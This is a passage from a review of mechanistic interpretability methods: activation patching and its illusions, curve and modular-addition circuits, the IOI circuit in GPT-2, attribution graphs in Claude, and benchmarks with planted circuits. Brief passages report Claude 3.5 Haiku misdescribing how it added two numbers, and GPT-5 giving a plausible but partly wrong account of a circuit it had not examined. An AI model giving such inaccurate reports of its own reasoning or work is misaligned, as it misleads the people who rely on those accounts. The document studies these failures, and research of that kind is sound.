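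When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer in these models therefore also removes the correction that would have followed, and the measured effect combines both losses. The corrections were absent at the start of training and developed gradually. Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, the subject of many influential patching experiments, so results from that model may not show how much these corrections matter in newer ones.

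### A direction that works for the wrong reason

An intervention can also succeed by making the network do something it doesn't normally do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The signal travels through h₃. The first unit also holds x but has no effect on the output. The second unit would affect the output, but it is always 0.

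With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along the direction that combines the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The difference between the inputs along this direction comes from the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, and the effect comes from the second, which is normally silent. Yet the output is the same as it would be if the direction carried x to the output.

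Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences in which Mary and John went to a store and John then handed something to somebody, stopping before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found that some attention heads, called S-inhibition heads, signal the position of the repeated name. Others, called name movers, use that signal to copy the other name instead.

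Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for the position signal between these groups of heads, both in a layer's neurons and in the residual stream. They swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model choose the wrong name. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

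| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name (%) | Answers that became the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction in the neurons | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| All the layer's neurons | −8 | 0.0 |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5 | 63.1 |
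| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

If the neurons normally carried the position signal, swapping all of them should have moved the model towards the wrong name. Instead, the swap slightly strengthened its preference for the right one. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. The residual-stream direction, by contrast, passed the same checks.

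They found similar directions for facts, such as one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This may explain why Peter Hase and colleagues could edit a fact in layers that didn't seem to store it.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test can reject correct answers. They apply it to h₃ in the small network by removing the part of h₃ that can't affect the output. Swapping along the remaining part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test h₃ seems to be an illusion too.

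That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues' definition of a swap requires length 1, and restoring it changes the result to 5. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden units could exchange their roles. Their case therefore depends on the evidence from real models.

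Wu and colleagues argue that a direction in GPT-2 that changes only 4.2% of answers is a failed search and should not have been mistaken for a discovery. Their own study of a larger model, Alpaca, had reached accuracies of around 85%. They also point out that a large percentage fall in preference can mean very little. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, its lead over the other name halves, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts may share a signal, so a part can matter even if changing it alone does not change the answer.

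Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so the search could succeed by finding any way to return the other fact's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues had done in the experiment on names.

The two teams largely agree about what GPT-2 does. Wu and colleagues' own search reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the neurons, and they conclude that the neurons carry hardly any information about position. They reject the word "illusion" because they think directions that mix active and inactive parts are an ordinary feature of the geometry of activations. Their view is reasonable if the aim is to learn what the network can do, but it doesn't make the normally inactive route part of the mechanism that produces the original answer.

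### The same experiment with different settings

Even a well-designed patching experiment involves choices that can change which parts appear important. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing a key word in a prompt with a similar word and adding random noise to the numbers that represent the key word. When they tested where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, adding noise produced a clear peak in apparent importance at the early-middle layers. The peak was two to five times lower when they replaced the word.

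Zhang and Nanda think noise can disrupt the mechanism itself. In GPT-2 Small, the name-mover heads normally gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name, these heads followed the same pattern with the names' roles reversed. When they added noise instead, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the model's preference for the correct name after a word replacement, but recovered only about half of it after noise.

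The results also depend on the choice of measure. After a word replacement, the average probability of the right name was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. Zhang and Nanda therefore missed one of two heads known to work against the right answer when they used probability, but found both when they used logits. With noise, patching five layers together also produced a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. A plot of such results can make a computation spread across several layers look as if it happens in one.

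Zhang and Nanda's results also depended on which word they corrupted. They missed most of the name movers when they changed the repeated name, but usually found all three when they changed the first two names. Every head they detected belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, so the variants differed mainly in which heads they missed. They recommend replacing words with similar ones, measuring logit differences and trying several key words.

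### What papers leave unstated

In their 2026 audit, Lin and Liu argue that interpretability papers rarely state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For activation patching, they list three: the parts under study account for all the causal routes, patching doesn't open a normally inactive route, and the measure reflects the behaviour of interest. Self-repair can violate the first, the direction in GPT-2's neurons violated the second, and the choice between probability and logits affects whether the third holds.

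The review began with ten papers, chosen deliberately rather than at random and coded by one person. None had a section on its identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out the claimed cause. Six discussed these assumptions partially and four not at all. None tested whether its assumptions could be false, though three did some related analysis. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, three did so with caveats, and two kept the measure separate from the causal claim.

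Two people then coded a larger sample of 30 papers. Again they found no dedicated sections. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the papers used a validation measure in place of an argument for identification. Agreement between the coders was modest on some questions (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give):

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 0.56 |
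| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 0.26 |
| Does it test whether the claim could be false? | 0.52 |
| Does it use validation in place of identification? | 0.43 |

When another person recoded the same papers, agreement with the earlier verdicts on disclosure was only 0.08.

A bigger limitation is that the coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. They couldn't normally tell from an abstract whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so finding none in the 30 papers adds almost nothing to finding none in the ten. Lin and Liu say the samples can't show how common the problem is across the field.

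Their slogan, "Validation is not identification", doesn't depend on the counts. A validation measure records what changed after an intervention, but identifying a mechanism requires a reason why that change supports it over the alternatives. In the copying network, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives a perfect result for every pair of inputs, yet the signal normally travels through h₃. More swaps of the same kind would raise confidence in the measurement without correcting the explanation.

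### What a successful intervention supports

Joshi and colleagues illustrate their warning about overstated claims with a language model that refuses harmful requests. If changing a layer's activations makes the model refuse more often, a researcher can conclude that the change causes refusals under the conditions tested. The result doesn't establish that the model normally refuses in this way, or that the change will work against new attempts to bypass its safeguards.

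A failed intervention supports even less, since overdetermination or self-repair could have hidden the part's role.

Establishing a mechanism from an effect requires evidence about what happens before and after the part that was changed. For their direction in GPT-2's residual stream, Makelov and colleagues showed that the S-inhibition heads write to it. They also calculated which direction would most change where the name movers attend. Its cosine similarity with their direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 typically for random directions. This explains how the position signal gets from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. Explaining how the S-inhibition heads get the information about which name appeared twice requires tracing the circuit further back.

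## Has any part of a network been fully worked out?

Researchers have traced a few circuits from the input to an output, or to a clearly defined point in between. These circuits are the best evidence that post-hoc methods can find mechanisms, but none has been fully explained, and the gaps are larger in larger models.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron, learned to sort photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. One of its early layers has ten neurons that seem to detect curves, each responding most strongly to a different orientation, though nobody trained the network to do this. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) set out to check whether these neurons really detect curves, which they expected to take a week but spent months on.

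Images optimised to excite these neurons always contained curves, even when the researchers pushed for variety. Since such images show only what excites a neuron most, Cammarata also labelled over 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons responded to them. The strongest responses were to curves of the right orientation. But strong responses are rare, and when the team weighted each response by its size, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and found that many "unrelated" photographs contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. That may well be right, but it makes the labelling a weak test, because apparent failures can be reclassified as successes.

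Drawings gave clearer results than photographs. Many of the photographs that most excited the neuron were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew plain curves of many sizes and orientations, and the best of these excited it up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour made little difference. They also drew angles, in case the neuron responded to any shape with the right orientation. Angles excited it less than curves did, and its response grew as the corners became rounder.

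Some of the neurons' behaviour remains puzzling. Barely visible changes to a drawing can shift their activation by several standard deviations. The neurons also respond to short lines sticking out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. This response might help the network recognise wheels and clock faces, or it might be a side effect of how the circuit is built. The team did not favour any of the explanations.

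In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then worked out how the network computes these responses, using a circuit of more than 50,000 parameters over five layers. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how the team grouped the neurons in these layers into families and followed the weights back to the image. The first layer detects small edges. Later layers combine edges into rough lines, then into lines and small curves, and finally into the larger curves that the ten neurons detect.

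At each step, a neuron has positive weights for pieces that lie along the shape it detects. For example, an arch detector can add up the outputs of a rising-line detector on the left, a level-line detector at the top and a falling-line detector on the right. The other curve detectors use rotated copies of the same design, which is why a short description can cover so many parameters.

To test this description, Olah wrote a small program that set the weights of an empty network by hand. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), he describes the result as a "clean room" version of hundreds of neurons over five layers. Its curve detectors responded to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations much as the originals did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test of the explanation. It is demanding because a description that left out an essential step would have produced a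 network that didn't work. But the hand-built version couldn't handle varied colours and textures as the original does, so Olah didn't reproduce the part of the circuit that provides this tolerance.

The explanation also doesn't cover how later layers use the curve detectors to recognise a dog or a clock. In the same 2020 talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. He added that nobody yet understood any non-trivial network completely.

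### Adding numbers on a circle

The most thorough account of a whole network is of one that does modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest until about the 10,000th pass through the data, when it became almost perfect on those too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

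They found that the network turns each number into an angle. It starts by representing a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and does the same for b. The attention heads and neurons then combine these values using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the output weights use these two values to compute cos(w(a + b − c)). The network does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results to get the logit for c.

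If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. The angle is then a whole number of full turns, so every cosine equals 1, its highest possible value. If c is wrong, none of the cosines can equal 1, because 113 is prime and neither k nor the size of the error is a multiple of it. But a single cosine can come very close. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high has an angle just one 113th of a turn short of 14 − 13 = 1 full turn, so it scores almost as well as the right one. The other values of k separate them:

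| k | Right answer | Answer 8 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The real network gives the five cosines slightly different weights, but the principle is the same.

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. They then found that ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five values of k, accounted for nearly all of the weights connecting the neurons to the output. The neurons' activity along these directions closely matched the sines and cosines of w(a + b) that the algorithm requires. A weighted sum of the five final cosines explained 95% of the variation in the logits.

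The ablations tested whether the network depended on these parts. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the error, while removing all the others reduced the error by 70%. Keeping only the neurons' activity along the ten directions halved the error, and removing only that activity made the network do worse than random guessing. The team also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the error by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. A network doing something unrelated probably wouldn't produce all of these results.

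The account also explained the sudden improvement. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the network began to build the algorithm after about 1,400 passes. Its performance on new pairs jumped much later, as training removed what the network had memorised.

The explanation is weakest for the neurons. The formulas describe their activations well, but fitting a formula to a neuron doesn't show how its weights and the ReLU function produce activations that follow it. How a network uses such waves to carry out the addition precisely is still a research question in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studies it in an even simpler network without attention.

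### The same sum by another route

Other networks learn to do the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the algorithm just described, which they call the Clock. The other had constant attention, so its heads couldn't change how much weight they gave each number. It also arranged the numbers in circles, but added them using a different method, which they call the Pizza.

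The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying values from one number by values from the other. The Pizza instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the point halfway between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs add to 4 on a clock, and the midpoints of all such pairs lie on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This requires only something like an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can compute easily.

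The Pizza method has a flaw. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The formulas for the logits show the same problem:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, so the network's output separates the correct answer less clearly from the others. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with constant attention. When they restricted the network to one circle, it answered 32.8% of sums correctly and failed when the numbers were a certain distance apart. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

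They also compared the two formulas with this network's logits, using one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who had tested only the Clock might have taken 75% as a fairly good result and blamed the rest on noise. The circles would have seemed to confirm the Clock, since both algorithms use them. They identified the Pizza by testing whether the network's confidence depends on the distance between the numbers, which is a point on which the two algorithms differ.

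Some of their networks used several imperfect Pizzas at once, and others used arrangements that weren't circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Even if that's true, the difference between them could still matter, because only the Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

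### Choosing between Mary and John

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one in GPT-2 Small that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified 26 attention heads that produce most of this behavior. They worked backwards from the output. At each stage, they used path patching to replace a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and looked for heads where this reduced the model's preference for "Mary".

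The first search found the three name movers. To check that these heads copy names in general, the team took the model's representation of various names and applied each head's output weights to it. The name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The next search found the four S-inhibition heads, and a third found the heads that supply those with information. The circuit has seven kinds of head:

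| Kind of head | What it does |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Produce a similar signal by finding the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
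| Name movers | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers, expecting the model to fail, but its preference for the correct name fell by only 5%.

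They then tested the circuit against three criteria. The first, faithfulness, is whether the circuit works as well as the whole model. When they fixed every head outside the circuit at its average activation, the right name's average lead in logits fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of the original.

The second criterion, completeness, requires the circuit and the model to have nearly the same average lead after both lose the same heads, whichever heads those are. If the difference is large, the model must have other parts that do the same job. The circuit passed when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or one kind at a time. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a difference as high as 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's average lead.

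The last criterion, minimality, is that every head in the circuit must be needed. Each head made a difference of at least 1% of the original lead in at least one test, though for some the difference wasn't much larger.

Faithfulness isn't enough, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one but failed even the easier completeness tests. The 87% also comes from a test that left all the blocks of neurons in place. Removing any one block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues left the neurons' role for later work and didn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

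The circuit also explains only part of how the model does the task. The model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of the prompts, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% on this task, probably because an answer there counts as right only if it is more probable than every other token, including words such as "the". The average activations that Wang and colleagues used keep the information that a name should come next, so their tests concern which name the model produces, not why it produces a name at all.

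Their account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model detects the repeated name and avoids it, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. However, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover.

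Makelov and colleagues later found a direction in the residual stream that supported the account of the position signal. McGrath and colleagues' results counted against Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout had produced the backup heads.

The circuit is now so well known that an AI system can evidently give a plausible description of it without having examined the model, which makes it a doubtful test for AI systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an explanation by GPT-5 that names the main kinds of head and refers to published work and tutorials. The explanation credits the discovery to Anthropic, although most of the team worked at Redwood Research. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as directly suppressing the logit for "John", when their main effect is to change where other heads attend.

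### Tracing a single answer in Claude

Wang and colleagues spent a long time on one behaviour of a small model. Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs to trace the steps behind any single answer, including answers from much larger models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can add to the output of every later block of neurons. They then replace the model's neurons with these features and leave its attention heads unchanged. The resulting "replacement model" for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features.

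The replacement model isn't very close to the original. The team tested the largest one they built for a small 18-layer model, using prompts that the original answered correctly but without great confidence. The two models had the same most likely next token on only half of these prompts.

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections. Suppose a block of neurons outputs 10 in some direction and the features provide only 7. The researchers insert an "error node" that supplies the missing 3. They also fix each head's attention to what it was when the original model processed the prompt. These changes guarantee that the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

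In the graph, each arrow shows how much one feature directly contributes to another. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 contributes 3. A complete graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, which the researchers then group and label by hand.

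One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph shows three paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features for saying that word's first letter in the right place, and then to features for saying "DAG". To test such graphs, the researchers changed features in the original model and checked whether the other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The changes generally matched the predictions in direction and pattern, with some exceptions.

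In a companion study, Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the end of that line, before the model began the next. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The intervention is good evidence that the model had selected the rhyming word in advance and that this selection affected the rest of the line.

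They also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together these gave 95. The model doesn't seem to carry digits or look up the whole sum in a stored table, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1.

These are the successful cases, and Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the research, reports that the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. The researchers themselves judged what counted as insight, and even a satisfying graph can leave out important steps. An error node has no arrows leading into it, so a graph can show that the node affected the answer but not what produced it. According to the notes, graphs are also harder to read when a feature works by preventing an output.

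Holding the attention patterns fixed causes a bigger gap. The graph shows what information the attention heads moved between words but not why they moved it. In the acronym example, "National" seems to have little influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect is on attention. In GPT-2's circuit for names, the crucial step is when the S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend. An attribution graph of the same sentence would show "Mary" reaching the output but not why "John" didn't.

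*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) says, with suitable caution, that the method's graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. The release lets outsiders apply the method to models with public weights, but they can't repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights aren't public.

### Findings from 2026

One way to avoid error nodes is to build circuits from the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons needed no more parts than circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper from the research group Transluce). Their method uses gradients to estimate which neurons matter for a particular output. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's choice between verbs such as "is" and "are".

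They also studied questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state. The model answers these by first working out the state. Small groups of neurons carried out this intermediate step, and changing their activity changed the final answer. This is better evidence than a readable graph alone because the intervention acts on parts the model uses, though other neurons may be involved too.

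A second finding is about a model's overall organisation. In July, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compared a part of the model, which the researchers call the "J-space", to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the J-space as lying in a band of intermediate layers and holding information that the model can report, and they see several close similarities to the human workspace.

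The press took this as news about consciousness, and *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, points out that there have been many earlier claims to read a language model's mind. As evidence about mechanism, the J-space differs from a circuit because it shows that a model can report what is in a certain space, but not how a particular piece of information got there or what later layers did with it. A traced circuit would have to show those steps, as the graph for "rabbit" began to do.

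### Why the small cases are more complete

Part of the reason is that small tasks have inputs that researchers can list or draw. Nanda and colleagues could run their network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the researchers who studied curves could generate them in any size and orientation. Nobody can list all the sentences in which a language model might have to choose a name. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, and adding one sentence about Mary produced behaviour they hadn't analysed.

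The tests also become less demanding. In the addition network, formulas could replace most of the neurons with almost no loss. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to run the replacement model without its error nodes. Even for the 18-layer model, the replacement's next token matched the original's only half the time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the evidence is mainly checks on chosen prompts, and a graph that is correct for one rhyme might not hold for another.

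Circuits also change with model size. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next model up, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affected the choice of name. But some of those heads didn't attend to either name, so the explanation for the smaller model couldn't be applied unchanged.

Some researchers have responded by training networks to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a language model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything that a task didn't need. The remaining circuits often had parts that matched ordinary concepts, joined by a small number of connections that people could follow. This makes a complete explanation more likely for networks built to be readable, but it leaves open how much of an ordinary network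 people could explain the same way.

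## Do the methods succeed when the right answer is known?

Nobody has an independent description of an ordinary language model's mechanism to check an explanation against, so researchers also test their methods on systems they already understand. Some contain a mechanism that people designed, and others are networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

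In a well-known test of this kind, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Engineers understand this chip at every level. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders and registers, and these carry out instructions. In a simulation, Jonas and Kording had access to all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

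Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected only some of the games. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs does something much simpler than its effect suggests, such as helping to add two digits, so it would be a mistake to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". The experiment correctly showed that the game needed the transistor, but not what the transistor did.

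Other methods found real patterns too. For example, an algorithm that grouped transistors by their wiring picked out those that store information. But none of the methods Jonas and Kording tried led them to the registers and instructions that engineering students learn about.

The chip is easier to study than a brain in one respect, because it doesn't adapt to damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanently destroying it caused only a temporary problem. But the chip test was unfair in that each game uses a large part of the chip. Jonas and Kording accept that removing transistors might have told them more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Researchers who study networks can choose such narrow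 tasks, and can also swap activations between runs, which has no equivalent among the methods tried on the chip. The chip study is therefore a better argument against naming parts after the behaviour they disrupt than against causal methods in general.

### Planting a circuit in a network

A closer test uses transformers with a known algorithm. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program might compute what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Anyone with the program knows exactly how the transformer works. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that these transformers are very unlike trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition.

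Gupta and colleagues therefore used gradient descent to train 86 networks that each contain a chosen circuit. Of these, 85 are based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit that chooses between Mary and John. The researchers assigned each step of the algorithm to a part of the network. During training, they replaced that part's activation with its activation on another input, and penalised the network if the output didn't change as the algorithm predicts.

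This isn't enough to guarantee that the network works as intended. Suppose it should compute 3x + 2, and its output is the sum of three parts:

a = 3x + 2, b = x, c = −x

For x = 1, a is 5 and b is 1, and the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. If a is the part assigned to the algorithm, swapping in its value from x = 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, the correct answer for x = 4. But swapping in b's value from x = 4 instead gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so a part that should be irrelevant affects the answer. Gupta and colleagues prevent this by also swapping the parts outside the circuit and penalising any change in the answer.

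Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main comparison until all passed both kinds of swap perfectly. Other interventions gave messier results. In one model, setting a typical part outside the circuit to zero changed 75% of the answers. They say the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though they also regard zeroing as unreliable. The training allows a part outside the circuit to contribute a constant amount, which zeroing removes. The planted circuits are therefore a reliable guide to which parts carry information for the task, but not to which parts the network can do without.

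### Which search methods found the circuit?

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods of finding the connections that belong to a circuit. ACDC, which works backwards from the output and discards each connection that has little effect when patched, performed best. It clearly outperformed a method that learns which parts of the network to switch off. A randomly chosen ACDC result is better than a randomly chosen result from that method about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, using circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two.

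A much faster method did about as well as ACDC. It uses integrated gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection, without patching each one separately. Estimates from plain gradients did poorly, perhaps because training the models to perfect scores had left their gradients very small. This weakens Gupta and colleagues' claim that a method which fails on these simple models won't work on the largest ones, because the way the circuits were planted could make a gradient-based method fail here.

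*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of methods on one network with a planted circuit for choosing between two names, and on ordinary models doing the same task. For the planted circuit, the score is the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5. The ordinary models have no known correct circuit, so *MIB* measured how far circuits of various sizes were from reproducing the model's behaviour, with 0 the best score.

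| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Plain gradients, replacing activations with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Similarity between activations, with no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
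| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Integrated gradients did well in both kinds of test. Patching each connection separately found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2, but in the planted network it tended to rank the wrong connections above the right ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. The method also misses connections that matter only in combination. The method based on similarity did reasonably well on the planted circuit but hardly better than random on Qwen.

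A method can therefore score high on faithfulness without finding the right connections. But the evidence on how well each method finds them comes from a single small network. The random ranking scored 0.44 there instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences between methods probably mean little.

Researchers have since improved on these results in a public competition. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out parts with unstable effects.

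### When the answer key is a guess

The other half of *MIB* tests methods that look for a variable inside a model, such as a city's continent. It checks their results against an algorithm that Mueller and colleagues propose and scores them by interchange-intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search did best. For continents in the language model Gemma 2, it scored 75% on average across layers, compared with 66% for choosing the best set of individual neurons and 64% for choosing the best set of sparse-autoencoder features.

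This comparison favours distributed alignment search, which learns its directions from the same kind of swap that determines the score. The dictionary features were fixed in advance and could only be selected. The result still counts against dictionaries as a way of finding known variables, because the neurons, also fixed in advance, did slightly better.

Every method did badly when Mueller and colleagues used it to look for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. On Gemma 2 the results were no better than chance, and on Llama 3.1 the best score was 65%. The methods may have failed, or these models may not carry digits. The second explanation is plausible because Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds without carrying. We can't judge the methods by these low scores without knowing how the models add.

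In the 2025 competition, methods with more flexible, non-linear mappings scored much higher on this half of the benchmark. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a network can pass such tests without implementing the algorithm if the mapping is flexible enough.

### Dictionaries for features that somebody chose

Researchers can test whether sparse autoencoders find the right features by generating activations from features they already know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation by summing about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each set to the correct number of features and the correct number to use at a time.

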